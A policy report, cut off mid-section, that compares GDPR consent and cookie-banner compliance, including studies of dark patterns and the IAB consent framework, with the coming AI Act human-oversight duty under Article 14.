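# Does the GDPR's Experience with Consent and Transparency Predict How the AI Act's Human-Oversight Duty Will Be Met?

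## Two open-ended duties: GDPR consent and AI Act oversight

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, governs how companies and public bodies may handle information about people. It has applied since 25 May 2018. Organisations that rely on a person's consent must make sure it is free and informed, and they must explain in clear language what they do with the data. The law mostly lets them decide how to do this. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, follows the same pattern. Companies that build AI systems for uses such as hiring, lending or exam scoring must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, but the companies largely decide what effective oversight looks like on a screen or in a working day.

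Companies responded to the GDPR with consent banners, long privacy notices and industry-wide consent software, and regulators spent years arguing with them about the results. This report asks whether that history predicts how companies will meet the human-oversight duty in Article 14 of the AI Act. The answer is most useful now, because the duty does not yet bind anyone. It starts on 2 December 2027 for hiring, lending and similar uses. Until then, developers can change their designs and standards bodies can rewrite the draft standard on oversight. Both will be harder once the software is widely used.

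### Rules and standards

A legal duty can be written as a rule, which specifies the means, or as an open-ended standard, which specifies the goal and leaves the means to whoever has to reach it. For a landlord, "Fit a smoke alarm on every floor" is a rule, and an inspector can check it with little dispute by counting the floors and the alarms. "Keep the house reasonably safe from fire" is a standard. It covers a blocked stairwell, which the alarm rule misses, and an alarm without a battery does not satisfy it. But the landlord has to work out what to do, and the inspector has to judge whether it was enough, possibly after a fire.

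Legislators tend to reach for standards when the cases vary too much for a single instruction. The "high-risk" systems to which Article 14 applies are a case in point: the overview in the European Commission's *AI Act* puts CV-sorting software and credit scoring in the same category as AI in robot-assisted surgery. A stop button makes obvious sense on a surgical robot. It makes rather less for a ranking of job applicants that is already sitting in a recruiter's inbox. Statutes are also slow to amend, so a text that prescribed one particular warning screen would soon look dated. (A less flattering reason is that legislators who cannot agree on the means can often agree on an adjective.)

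An open-ended duty leaves someone else to settle its content later. In its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, left it to controllers, the bodies that decide why and how to process personal data, "to innovate to find new solutions" within the law. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) argue in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that if Article 14 stays equally vague, small businesses will not know whether they comply. They also warn that virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, particularly if auditors accept justifications that a company composes after the fact. Both problems come from the same vagueness, which would leave a cautious company unsure of its position and allow a careless one to claim compliance.

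### Consent and transparency in the GDPR

Consent is one of six legal grounds on which a controller may process personal data. Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines it as freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Article 7 adds that the controller must be able to demonstrate that the person consented. A request for consent inside a longer written declaration must stand out from the rest and use plain language. People may withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it. Anyone assessing whether consent was freely given must pay close attention to whether the controller made its service conditional on data that the service did not need.

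These adjectives are precise enough to decide cases. The Board's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* give the example of a photo-editing app that will not run unless users switch on location tracking and accept behavioural advertising. Editing photos requires neither, so the consent is not freely given. The Board is similarly sceptical of employers who ask their staff for consent to workplace cameras, since few employees would feel safe refusing. But the adjectives do not specify how many buttons or how much text a consent request should have, or on which screen it should appear.

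Articles 12 to 14 of the GDPR deal with transparency. Article 12 requires information to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, and written in clear and plain language. Article 13 lists, in twelve lettered points, what controllers must tell people when collecting data directly from them. The list includes the controller's identity and purposes, storage periods and the right to complain, and ends with "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Article 14 of the GDPR, which is unrelated to Article 14 of the AI Act, contains a similar list for data obtained from elsewhere and gives the controller at most a month to inform the person.

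So the manner is a standard, while the content is close to a rule, and the two are in tension. A controller can show an inspector that it has covered every point on the list, but it has only its own opinion that it has been concise. The maximum fine for either kind of breach, or for invalid consent, is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The origin of the cookie banner

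The consent rule behind cookie banners, the most familiar product of the GDPR, is in Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive of 2002 (the amended wording is in Eduverse's *Security, confidentiality and the cookie rule*). Anyone who wants to store information on a user's device, or read information already there, must first give the user clear and comprehensive information and get their consent. The rule exempts storage that serves only to transmit a communication or is strictly necessary to provide an online service the user has explicitly requested. A web shop may therefore remember what is in the basket without asking, but it needs consent to place an advertising tracker.

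Article 2(f) of the directive, reproduced in La Quadrature du Net's *Telecoms Package ePrivacy Original Directives*, takes its definition of consent from the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive. The GDPR repealed the 1995 directive, and under Article 94(2) every reference to it became a reference to the GDPR. From May 2018, the cookie rule therefore required a stricter form of consent, given by a clear affirmative action, although the rule's wording had not changed.

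Article 95 of the GDPR raised a possible objection, because it rules out additional obligations for providers of public electronic communications services on matters where the ePrivacy Directive already imposes specific obligations with the same objective. The Board replies in the *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* that the conditions for valid consent are preconditions for lawful processing and so add no obligation.

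The ePrivacy Directive requires every website that wants to set a non-essential cookie to ask for consent, and the GDPR sets the standard that consent must meet. The two laws together produced the large number of cookie banners. Although "effective" in the AI Act is as vague as "informed" in the GDPR, that vagueness alone is not enough reason to expect a similar flood from the AI Act.

### Article 14 of the AI Act, paragraph by paragraph

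Article 14 of the AI Act has a forerunner in Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions made solely by automated means, but Article 14 is longer and quite different. The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the article's five paragraphs as they stood on 27 July 2026.

The first paragraph contains the basic duty, which is to design high-risk systems, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The article does not define "effectively". The closest it comes is in the second paragraph, where the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in the system's intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. That paragraph singles out risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy, so oversight is partly a backstop to those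 requirements.

Under the third paragraph, the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider (the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name) can build measures into the system where technically feasible. It can instead identify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out, or it can do both.

The fourth paragraph is the most detailed. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

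- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or halt it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

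These differ in how easily a company can prove that it has met them. A screenshot can show that an override function exists, but somebody would have to test people for understanding and correct interpretation. The item on automation bias is the strangest of the five because it requires only awareness. A person can know that people defer to machines and still defer to this one. One slide in a training course might satisfy the wording. The paragraph is about enabling people, and it sets neither a share of wrong outputs that an overseer has to catch nor an override rate (the share of outputs that overseers change or reject).

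The fifth paragraph applies only to remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in camera footage. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must verify it separately. EU or national law may lift this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which probably account for much of the use. This is the only paragraph of Article 14 that comes close to a rule, because a court can easily check how many people verified a match, but it must still judge whether two officers who looked at the same match on the same screen verified it separately.

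### Who owes what

Suppose a software company sells a credit-scoring system to a bank. The software company is the provider, so Article 14 makes it responsible for the interface, the override function and the explanations of what a score means. The bank is the deployer, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out its duties. The bank must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system, suspend it if the bank has reason to think that even proper use may present a risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Loan applicants must be told that they are subject to a high-risk system. If the bank complies with the internal-governance rules of financial services law, the AI Act treats its monitoring duty as fulfilled.

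Article 26(3) then preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. The provider can put an override button on the screen, but it cannot stop the bank from giving one employee several hundred applications a day. The bank, in turn, cannot redraw the screen. If the oversight turns out to be worthless, each can blame the other's part, and both will probably cite the instructions for use, which the provider wrote and the bank had to follow. The GDPR's consent duty is simpler, because a website that buys its banner from a software vendor must still, as controller, demonstrate valid consent for its own processing.

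### The AI omnibus and the new dates

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), generally known as the AI omnibus, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

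The stated reason is that standards, guidance and national authorities were all late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked for technical standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and the others, including oversight, were still in development. Harmonised standards matter because, once the Official Journal lists one, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

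The Official Journal dates the Parliament's vote on the omnibus to 16 June 2026, the Council's decision to 29 June and the signature to 8 July. The omnibus was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later. The European Parliament's resolution, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), is also dated 16 June, so the same timeline is wrong to give 29 May as the adoption date.

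The omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it replaced Article 4, on AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Now they must take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. Article 26 still separately requires overseers to be competent and trained. However, VDE, a German technology association, explains "competence" in Article 26 by reference to Article 4, and a company that reads it the same way may conclude that overseers now need less competence.

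Three other changes affect how far oversight duties will reach. The Commission must specify by August 2027 where it will limit requirements, potentially including Article 14, for Annex I products whose own safety laws protect people equally well. Its guidelines on the high-risk requirements must now also cover deployers' duties under Article 26. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, except that providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Because the exemption applies to the model rather than to each copy, a CV-sorting product first sold in November 2027 can still be sold to new customers afterwards, unchanged, without complying with Article 14. Software rarely stays unchanged for long, but what counts as a "significant" change is also open-ended.

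Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels only bought itself time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and objects that the changes did not reduce those demands. The description is roughly accurate for Article 14, which has the same wording but now applies from a later date.

### What a prediction has to get right

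A useful forecast must specify what form compliance will take, how good it will be, and how enforcement will affect both. The prediction that "companies will do the minimum" is almost impossible to refute and doesn't help anyone drafting a standard.

Form means what companies will visibly produce. The GDPR led to banners, notices and records of consent, and Article 14 might lead to override buttons, training certificates and on-screen warnings about automation bias. Langer and colleagues expect tests of compliance to fall somewhere between a checklist (is there a stop button, has the overseer had training) and experiments with real overseers. Predictions about form are the easy ones to check, since documents and screenshots are enough.

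Quality is whether the form achieves its purpose, meaning that the website visitor understood and chose freely, or that the overseer notices a wrong credit score. Langer and colleagues suggest measuring this with studies in which overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record which faulty outputs they detect. Such studies are expensive, and a result from a hospital may not carry over to a bank. For some harms, there is no agreed standard for which outputs are faulty. Fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once, so two competent researchers could judge the same decision differently.

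A forecast should also indicate roughly how long correction will take once authorities begin to object, and whether their pressure will change what people see and do or only the paperwork behind it. If companies meet a duty badly for two years and decently thereafter, the remedy is patience and a well-funded regulator, but if they keep meeting it badly, the text of the law needs to change.

The GDPR might be a good guide to how providers design oversight tools but a poor guide to how deployers use them. Providers could well ship an oversight screen as perfunctory as any cookie banner, but a bank might still have its staff check the scores carefully because it loses money on every bad loan.

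## Cookie banners and what they did to consent

Unlike a bank that checks credit scores, a website funded by advertising has no financial reason of its own to make its consent banner work well. When a visitor accepts tracking, the site's advertising partners can store an identifier in the visitor's browser, recognise that browser on other sites and choose advertisements to match. Advertisers generally pay more to reach someone they recognise, so a visitor who refuses still sees advertisements, but usually cheaper ones. The website, which designs the banner, therefore usually earns more when visitors accept.

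Some publishers charge visitors who refuse tracking. *When the Abyss Looks Back* (Singh, Jin and Kim, 2026) reproduces a banner from the German magazine Hörzu that asks these visitors for €4, and one from the Spanish newspaper El Confidencial that asks for €36. The prices suggest that publishers regard a refusal as lost income. They are a poor guide to how much publishers earn from consent, though, because publishers also have to consider what readers will pay.

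### How four adjectives became a pop-up

Each of the four adjectives in the GDPR's definition of consent accounts for some part of the banner.

Unambiguous consent takes a clear affirmative action, so the visitor needs something to click. The site may not set an advertising cookie before that click, and its operator wants to set one as soon as the page loads, so the request appears as a pop-up while the visitor is trying to read something else. For consent to be freely given, visitors need a way to refuse, and regulators have generally taken this to mean that refusing should be about as easy as accepting. Specific consent requires separate choices for separate purposes, such as audience measurement and advertising. To be informed, people need to know what those purposes are and which companies will receive the data. The site must also record the answer and let people withdraw consent later,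 often through a small cookie icon in the corner of the page.

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual cookie banner as having up to three pages. The first has a general statement and a button to accept everything, sometimes with another to refuse everything. The second lists purposes with a switch for each, and the third lists the companies. On the British sites in the study, the median list had 315 companies. Where sites described these companies, the descriptions averaged 7,985 words, or roughly 32 minutes of reading.

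The pop-up therefore addresses all four of the GDPR's conditions for consent (freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous), but it puts the accept button, which earns the site money, on the first page and most of the information on later pages. When Nouwens and colleagues (2020) watched 40 people use such pop-ups, 93% of interactions never went beyond the first page. Only 17 of 1,280 answers selected particular purposes or companies. A site can include every item the law lists and still receive consent that is neither specific nor informed.

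Many websites use a consent management platform, third-party software that shows the cookie banner and records the visitor's choice. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) found such platforms on 11.6% of the sites it studied in 2018 and on 40.3% in 2024. A small business that wanted a neutral banner could not always get one from its supplier. In one analysis reported in the research review *SoK* (2023), 38% of platforms offered no design free of nudges.

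### Banners before and after May 2018

Websites were using cookie banners, and ignoring their purpose, before the GDPR. *Uncovering the Flop of the EU Cookie Law* (2017) reports that about four in five of the sites in one test installed profiling cookies before the visitor consented.

*We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling, Utz and colleagues, 2018) tracked the 500 most popular websites in each of the 28 EU member states, 6,579 sites in all, through the months around the GDPR's start date. The share showing a consent banner rose from 46.1% in January 2018 to 62.1% by the end of May and 63.2% by October. The increase was largest in Italy, from 21.3% to 66.7%.

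Tracking hardly changed. Degeling and colleagues found 147 sites that stopped using tracking software and only 37 that began to ask for explicit consent before turning it on. Thousands of companies had made some visible change by the deadline, but most had not changed the tracking that the banner was supposed to control. This is probably the most useful finding from 2018 for forecasting how companies will meet Article 14 of the AI Act, because it shows that a form of compliance can spread quickly and have little effect.

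The banners of that summer were also crude. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) examined a random sample of 1,000 of the banners they had collected in August 2018. Of these, 27.8% were announcements that offered no choice, 68.0% had a single button to agree, and only 3.2% showed "accept" and "decline" together. Most (92.3%) did link to a privacy policy, which is about the easiest thing a website can add.

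More than half of the sample (57.4%) steered visitors towards agreeing, for instance with a coloured button or pre-ticked boxes. Designers call this a dark pattern, an interface that steers users towards a choice they would not otherwise make. Testing whether an interface fits that definition requires an experiment, because the definition depends on what users would otherwise do.

### Which designs raise the yes rate

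Utz and colleagues ran three cookie-banner experiments on a German e-commerce site between November 2018 and March 2019, with 82,890 visitors. They showed successive visitors different versions of the banner and logged what each one clicked.

The position of a cookie banner strongly affected whether visitors responded to it. When the banner was a box at the bottom left of the screen, 37.1% of visitors responded, compared with 2.9% when it was a thin bar across the top, probably because the box covered the text they had come to read.

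Colour had a moderate effect. On a banner with only an "accept" option, 39.2% of mobile visitors clicked when the option was a plain text link and 50.8% when it was a highlighted button. On desktop, the figures were 21.1% and 26.9%.

Pre-ticked boxes had the largest effect. When the site had ticked every category or company in advance, around 30% of mobile visitors and 10% of desktop visitors accepted them all. When the boxes started empty, fewer than 0.1% accepted them all, and between 1% and 4% ticked at least one. Utz and colleagues then compared their results with about three million records from Cookiebot, a consent management platform. Among the people in those records who made a decision, 98.8% accepted everything if the boxes started ticked and 5.6% if they started empty. Cookiebot's customers had chosen their own settings, so differences between their audiences may explain some of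 this 93-point gap, but probably not much. People mostly left the boxes as they found them, so a site's acceptance rate is a poor guide to how many visitors wanted tracking.

The review *SoK* adds that people who accept through defaults remember less of what they agreed to, and regret it more.

Nouwens and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of the refuse button in an experiment. Their 40 participants installed a browser extension that inserted consent pop-ups into the sites they normally visited. Every participant saw each of eight designs four times, in varying order. Removing "reject all" from the opening page, so that refusing took at least one more click, raised acceptance by 22.0 percentage points for pop-ups that blocked the page and by 23.1 points for banners that did not. Showing more detail on the opening page (purposes, companies or both) lowered acceptance by 9 to 20 points.

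The exact figure is uncertain because the participants were mostly young, university-educated and recruited through a computer science mailing list, and all lived in the United States, where few people were used to such pop-ups. One of the printed confidence intervals is also wrong, since its upper end is below the estimate. But the same people saw both versions, so differences between groups cannot explain the effect, and *SoK* gives a similar range of 20 to 30 points across studies.

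There is less evidence on repeated asking. *Circumvention by design* (2020), an analysis of cookie notices on news sites, lists repeated intrusion as a dark pattern, but neither of the two experiments varied how often a site asked again after a refusal. Simple probability suggests it could matter a lot. If a site saves acceptances but not refusals, and someone who dislikes tracking clicks "accept" in haste or by accident one time in ten, there is a 65% chance that the site will have recorded that person's consent after ten visits.

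### One million visitors

To see the effect of hiding the "reject" button, suppose a website has one million visitors, all of whom must answer a pop-up before they can read anything, and that half accept when "accept" and "reject" are side by side. The site records 500,000 consents. It then moves "reject" to the next page and changes nothing else.

Adding the measured 22 points raises the acceptance rate from 50% to 72%, which gives the site 720,000 consents. The increase of 220,000 would be the same from a different starting rate, as long as the rate had room to rise by 22 points. Across the experiment's confidence interval, the increase ranges from 149,000 to 290,000.

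In this example, about 31% of the consents on file come from people who would not have given them on the other screen, even though nobody's view of tracking has changed. The site cannot identify those people, because it records reluctant and enthusiastic consent in the same way. If each consent brings in one extra cent, moving the button earns the site an extra €2,200 per million visitors.

There are fewer extra consents if visitors can ignore the question. Utz and colleagues achieved a response rate of at most 37.1% by changing only the position of a banner that did not block the page. At that rate, 371,000 of a million visitors answer, and the extra consents come to about 86,000. A site that wants more consents therefore has a reason to block the page as well.

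### How many banners met the minimum conditions

Designs that raise consent rates appear to have been common. In September 2019, Nouwens and colleagues (2020) checked the 10,000 most popular websites in the United Kingdom and collected 680 banners from the five leading consent management platforms. They set three conditions that software could test: the visitor must actively consent, refusing everything must take no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional box may start ticked. Only 11.8% of the banners met all three.

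Half of the sites had no button to refuse everything, and 56.2% ticked optional boxes in advance. About a third treated some other behaviour as agreement, including 16.8% that counted a visit to the site alone. At most 11.8% of sites complied with the law, and the true share could be lower because the software did not judge whether the text was clear or the buttons equally prominent. *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025) cites another analysis in which 61% of banners described their practices too vaguely.

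A cookie banner can look fair and still record the wrong choice. Matte, Bielova and Santos (2019), in *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, compared what visitors chose with what the banner stored in the browser for advertisers to read, which was possible because the storage format of the advertising industry's consent framework is public. Among 28,257 European websites, they found 1,426 with banners built on that framework, and 141 of these recorded consent before the visitor had chosen anything. They also tested refusals by hand on a subset of 560 sites, where 38 offered no way to refuse and 27 recorded consent after the visitor had refused. Of the 560 sites, 54% showed at least one suspected violation.

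Matte and colleagues call these violations suspected because only a court can confirm them, and they could not always tell whether the website or its platform was responsible. Their method is relevant to the AI Act. A screenshot of the banner on any of those 27 sites would have shown an option to refuse, but an inspector had to look at the stored data to discover that refusing did nothing.

### What changed by 2026

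Refuse buttons have become much more common on cookie banners. Dimova and colleagues used web archives to rebuild old versions of 11,364 websites in 30 countries and followed the 2,479 that had a banner throughout. The share of these offering both acceptance and refusal rose from 2.9% in September 2018 to 30.7% in September 2024, with much of the increase coming in 2022 and from the start of 2024. The method caught only about half of the banners that people found by hand, so the trend is more reliable than the percentages themselves. Even so, more than two thirds of these sites apparently still lacked at least one of these options six years after the GDPR began to apply.

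A broader snapshot is less encouraging. *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025) examined 254,148 popular sites in 31 countries. It found consent banners on 67% of the sites but found only 15% minimally compliant, mostly because the others had no refuse option. Comparing this with the 11.8% from 2019 doesn't show that almost nothing had improved, because the earlier figure covers five platforms in one country. The archive study is better evidence of change because it follows the same sites.

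The two studies also differ on who determines the design. Nouwens and colleagues (2025) attribute 18% of the variation in compliance to the choice of consent management platform and urge other researchers to study how much control those suppliers have. Dimova and colleagues think website owners drove the improvement, because banners with and without a platform improved at similar times. These claims are compatible, since a supplier's default settings can explain why one site's banner is better than another's in a given year, while owners' decisions can explain why both improve over time. In 2024, 55.2% of the sites using Cookiebot had a refuse option, against 26.7% of those without a recognised platform and 13.4% of those using a free tool called Cookies Consent.

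In the most recent measurement, Singh and colleagues examined more than the refuse button. They built a tool that reads banners, clicks through them and monitors cookies at each step. Between January and October 2025 they ran it on 14,000 sites, including 2,000 from the EU, where it found 838 banners. They describe nine "newly evolved" dark patterns.

| Pattern | EU banners (of 838) | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
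| Opening screen does not define cookies | 837 | over 99% |
| Refusing takes more clicks than accepting | 518 | 62% |
| Opening screen does not state purposes | 428 | 51% |
| Site sets cookies before any choice | 375 | 45% |
| Tool finds no way to withdraw consent | 358 | 43% |
| Withdrawal is possible but difficult | 275 | 33% |
| Site still sets cookies after a refusal | 196 | 23% |
| Banner gives no clear legal basis | 170 | 20% |
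| Visitor must pay to refuse | 72 | 9% |

The most common pattern in these figures is only a missing explanation of what a cookie is, which Singh and colleagues concede the law does not always require. They report 57% for difficult withdrawal in the EU, but that figure matches the 480 sites where the tool found some way to withdraw, not all 838. Some of the cookies that remain after a refusal may be ones the site is allowed to keep.

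The results for older patterns are harder to believe. Across nearly 2,000 banners worldwide, the tool detected none that highlighted the "accept" button or moved refusal to a later page. Yet it also found that refusing takes extra clicks on most of them, and the usual reason for an extra click is that the option to refuse is on a later page. The paper attributes the disappearance of accept-only banners to fines, but a detection fault seems at least as likely, given how many such banners the other two studies found.

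"Newly evolved" also overstates the change. By early 2020, researchers had already measured banners that took more clicks to refuse than to accept, and sites that recorded consent before users had made any choice. Charging users who refuse and making consent hard to withdraw are newer additions to the list, but the evidence does not establish that websites invented them as regulators closed off older practices. Withdrawal may have been this difficult all along, since there are no comparable measurements from 2019.

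### Taking consent back

The GDPR requires sites to make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it, but a site gains nothing by doing so, and visitors rarely see the withdrawal screen unless they look for it. In *Johnny Can't Revoke Consent Either*, Kancherla, Santos and colleagues (2024) looked for withdrawal options on the world's 200 most popular web domains between March and June 2024. Of the 158 they could reach, about a fifth sent people to a different interface or medium to withdraw. About a fifth required two or more steps to find the option, whereas the accept button had been on the screen from the start.

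Even when visitors found the option to withdraw consent, using it often did not fully work. Of 120 sites tested, 69 kept their advertising and analytics cookies after the visitor had withdrawn consent. In a larger group of sites with recognised platforms, Kancherla and colleagues found 101 that had told other companies when a visitor consented but not when the visitor withdrew that consent. Those companies could unknowingly continue to use the data after the withdrawal.

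Kancherla and colleagues found that only 2.5% of the sites in their study had no means of withdrawal, far below the 43% in the table above. The samples differ, but Kancherla and colleagues also searched each site by hand, while Singh and colleagues used software that looked for certain words and icons. The lower figure is probably a better measure of whether withdrawal exists, and the higher one of how obvious it is.

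Some of the failure is technical. As Degeling and colleagues explain, a website can delete its own cookies, but browser security prevents it from deleting another company's. It must ask that company to act, and not every company offers a way to make that request. Even if a regulator required a more prominent withdrawal button, the button would not stop the tracking on some sites.

### Consent fatigue and the hours lost

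Consent fatigue is the habit of clicking through consent requests without reading them because there are so many. Almost everyone who uses the web in Europe will recognise this description, and research supports part of it.

Experiments show that people answer cookie banners quickly and ignore much of what is in them. In the German experiments, the median response time was four to five seconds on simple banners and seven to eight on those with several boxes. In the American experiment, participants who saw a scrollable list of purposes or companies left it untouched 69% of the time. Utz and colleagues also surveyed a small number of visitors. Of the 61 who had clicked the banner, 44 said it annoyed them and 13 said they had clicked out of habit.

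None of this measures fatigue, which is a change over time. To test for it, researchers would need to check whether the same people read less at their thousandth banner than at their tenth, or vary how many banners different people receive. Utz and colleagues state as background that banners had quickly tired people out, but their experiments compared designs on a single site. Some participants in Nouwens and colleagues' (2020) study complained about how often the pop-ups appeared, but the researchers say it is unclear whether people avoided detailed choices because they were tired, uninterested or unable to make them.

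A fast click has other possible explanations. Someone who always refuses doesn't need to read the text again. Others misunderstand what refusal does. When Utz and colleagues asked what would happen after clicking "decline", 28 of 94 people expected to lose access to the website. The remedy depends on the explanation. If the number of requests is the problem, people should be able to answer once in their browser, as the Commission's GDPR omnibus proposal of November 2025 envisages. If people misunderstand refusal, a sentence on the banner might help more. The same uncertainty will arise when an employee approves an AI system's recommendations in a few seconds each, because that speed could come from boredom or experience.

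Estimates of the hours Europeans lose to cookie banners deserve more suspicion than they usually get. They are calculated by multiplying the number of banners a person sees by the seconds each one takes and by the population. At three banners a day and five seconds each, a person spends about an hour and a half a year on them, or roughly 150 million hours for every 100 million people. At one banner a day, the total is 50 million. Any plausible inputs produce a large total, but its size depends heavily on the number of banners per day, which none of these experiments measured.

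The time spent on each banner is also uncertain. The German medians cover only visitors who answered, and most ignored the banner even in the position that drew the most responses. Utz and colleagues could not tell when a visitor started to look at the banner, so the measured times may include time spent reading the page. Total hours are also a bad measure of whether consent works. A person who clicks a bright "accept" button at once spends less time than one who looks for the refusal option on the next page, so the total can fall as banners get better at steering people to accept.

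## The advertising industry's standard for recording consent

A visitor's answer to a cookie banner has to reach the companies that want to track that visitor. A commercial website may work with hundreds of these companies, and they need the answer in the fraction of a second before an advertisement loads. The GDPR sets no method for passing it on, but IAB Europe, a Brussels trade association for online advertising, introduced one in 2018. Its Transparency and Consent Framework combines technical specifications, policies and a contract. Kancherla and colleagues call it the de facto standard for consent banners in the EU.

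### From the click to the auction

Websites sell much of their advertising space through real-time bidding, an automatic auction that runs while the page loads. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *Decision on the merits 21/2022 of 2 February 2022* (2022) describes how the website's software offers the space to an exchange, the exchange sends a "bid request" to hundreds of companies, and the winner's advertisement appears. A bid request can include the page's address, the device model, the visitor's location, year of birth, gender and interests, and an identifier for recognising the same person elsewhere. Companies that lose the auction also receive this information, so they too need a legal ground for using it.

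Companies that want to receive consent through the framework join IAB Europe's Global Vendor List. *Impossible Asks* (Veale, Nouwens and Teixeira Santos, 2022) puts the annual fee at €1,200 and the number of vendors at 790 in February 2022. By October 2026 there were 953 (Rijo, 2026, *Global Vendor List*). Each vendor declares how it uses data by choosing from a fixed list of purposes, such as "measure content performance". IAB Europe writes the description of each purpose, and vendors may not substitute their own.

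The consent management platform, the software that runs the banner, connects this list to the visitor. It first looks for an earlier answer on the visitor's device. If it finds none, it shows the banner, converts the response into a line of characters called the TC String, and stores that line in a cookie.

The string is essentially a row of yes-or-no answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If there were only three purposes and four vendors, a visitor who allowed the first two purposes and the first and last vendors would produce 110 and 1001. A real string encodes much longer rows, along with some technical details, as letters and numbers. It travels with the bid request, and each vendor decodes it and looks up its own position. A vendor that finds a zero is supposed not to use the data, but the string cannot enforce this.

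### Who sells the banners

Consent management platforms appeared in early 2018, according to Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022) in *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law*. In August 2019, five firms (Quantcast, OneTrust, TrustArc, Cookiebot and Crownpeak) held about 58% of the market, according to a count cited by Nouwens and colleagues (2020).

The suppliers' customers are websites, most of which earn more when visitors accept. Quantcast reported that over 90% of a billion users had consented, a rate that would appeal to publishers. The framework fixed the wording of the purposes and the format of the record but gave suppliers some freedom over the screen, including the buttons. Few suppliers had much reason to use that freedom to make refusing easier. But because the market was concentrated, regulators could have changed a large share of Europe's banners by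 getting five companies to change their templates, so Nouwens and colleagues recommended that regulators start with those companies.

### A record in place of consent

Article 7(1) of the GDPR requires companies that rely on consent to be able to demonstrate it, which is difficult for an advertising company that has never dealt with the visitor and did not design the banner. The consent string gives such a company a record to keep on file.

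The standard also makes it easier for each party to rely on another. Veale and colleagues describe how vendors trust the assurances they receive, platforms say publishers configure the banners, publishers say they follow the industry's rules, and advertisers say they merely buy a service. IAB Europe said it only provided a tool.

A consent string proves only that some software recorded a "yes". It does not show whether the visitor could find the refuse button or understood the purposes. It does not even prove that the visitor clicked anything, since Matte and colleagues found that some sites stored consent before the visitor had made a choice. In the terms that the Belgian Data Protection Authority examined, IAB Europe expressly declined to guarantee that platforms and publishers had collected consent in line with the GDPR. A vendor could therefore hold millions of correctly formatted records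 without being able to demonstrate that any of them reflected valid consent.

The law encouraged this substitution to some extent, because it requires both real consent and proof of it, and software can produce proof far more easily than it can obtain real consent.

### What the framework's checks examined

The Belgian authority's inspectors concluded that IAB Europe did too little to monitor its participants. Under the framework's policies, a platform could keep exchanging data with a publisher even when it had good reason to think the publisher was breaking the rules. The policies prohibited false strings, so IAB Europe had evidently foreseen them. But according to Veale and colleagues' account of the decision, it had no technical or organisational means of detecting them.

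In August 2021, while the case was pending, IAB Europe announced a compliance programme that relied on automated audits of vendors' software running on live websites. Such audits can catch a vendor that sets a cookie without permission. But as Veale and colleagues point out, most real-time bidding activity takes place between companies' servers, where a tool that inspects web pages cannot detect it. A vendor that received a user's refusal but still added the visit to that user's profile would probably pass.

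IAB Europe was also an awkward choice of auditor because the companies it audited helped fund it. At €1,200 each, 790 vendors would have contributed about €948,000 a year, more than a third of its €2.5 million turnover. When IAB Europe sanctions a vendor by removing it from the list, the vendor also disappears from the banners, so visitors can no longer use them to tell that vendor they are withdrawing consent.

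Outsiders could at least check the part of the system that runs in the browser, using little more than the browser itself. In 2024, six years after the framework began, Kancherla and colleagues revoked consent on 136 websites that used it and then read the consent strings. On 22 of those sites, the string still recorded consent.

### What the authority and the courts decided

In September 2018, campaigners complained to the British and Irish regulators about real-time bidding, and complaints followed in twelve other EU countries by the end of 2019. The part of the complaints about IAB Europe went to the Belgian authority because the association is based in Brussels.

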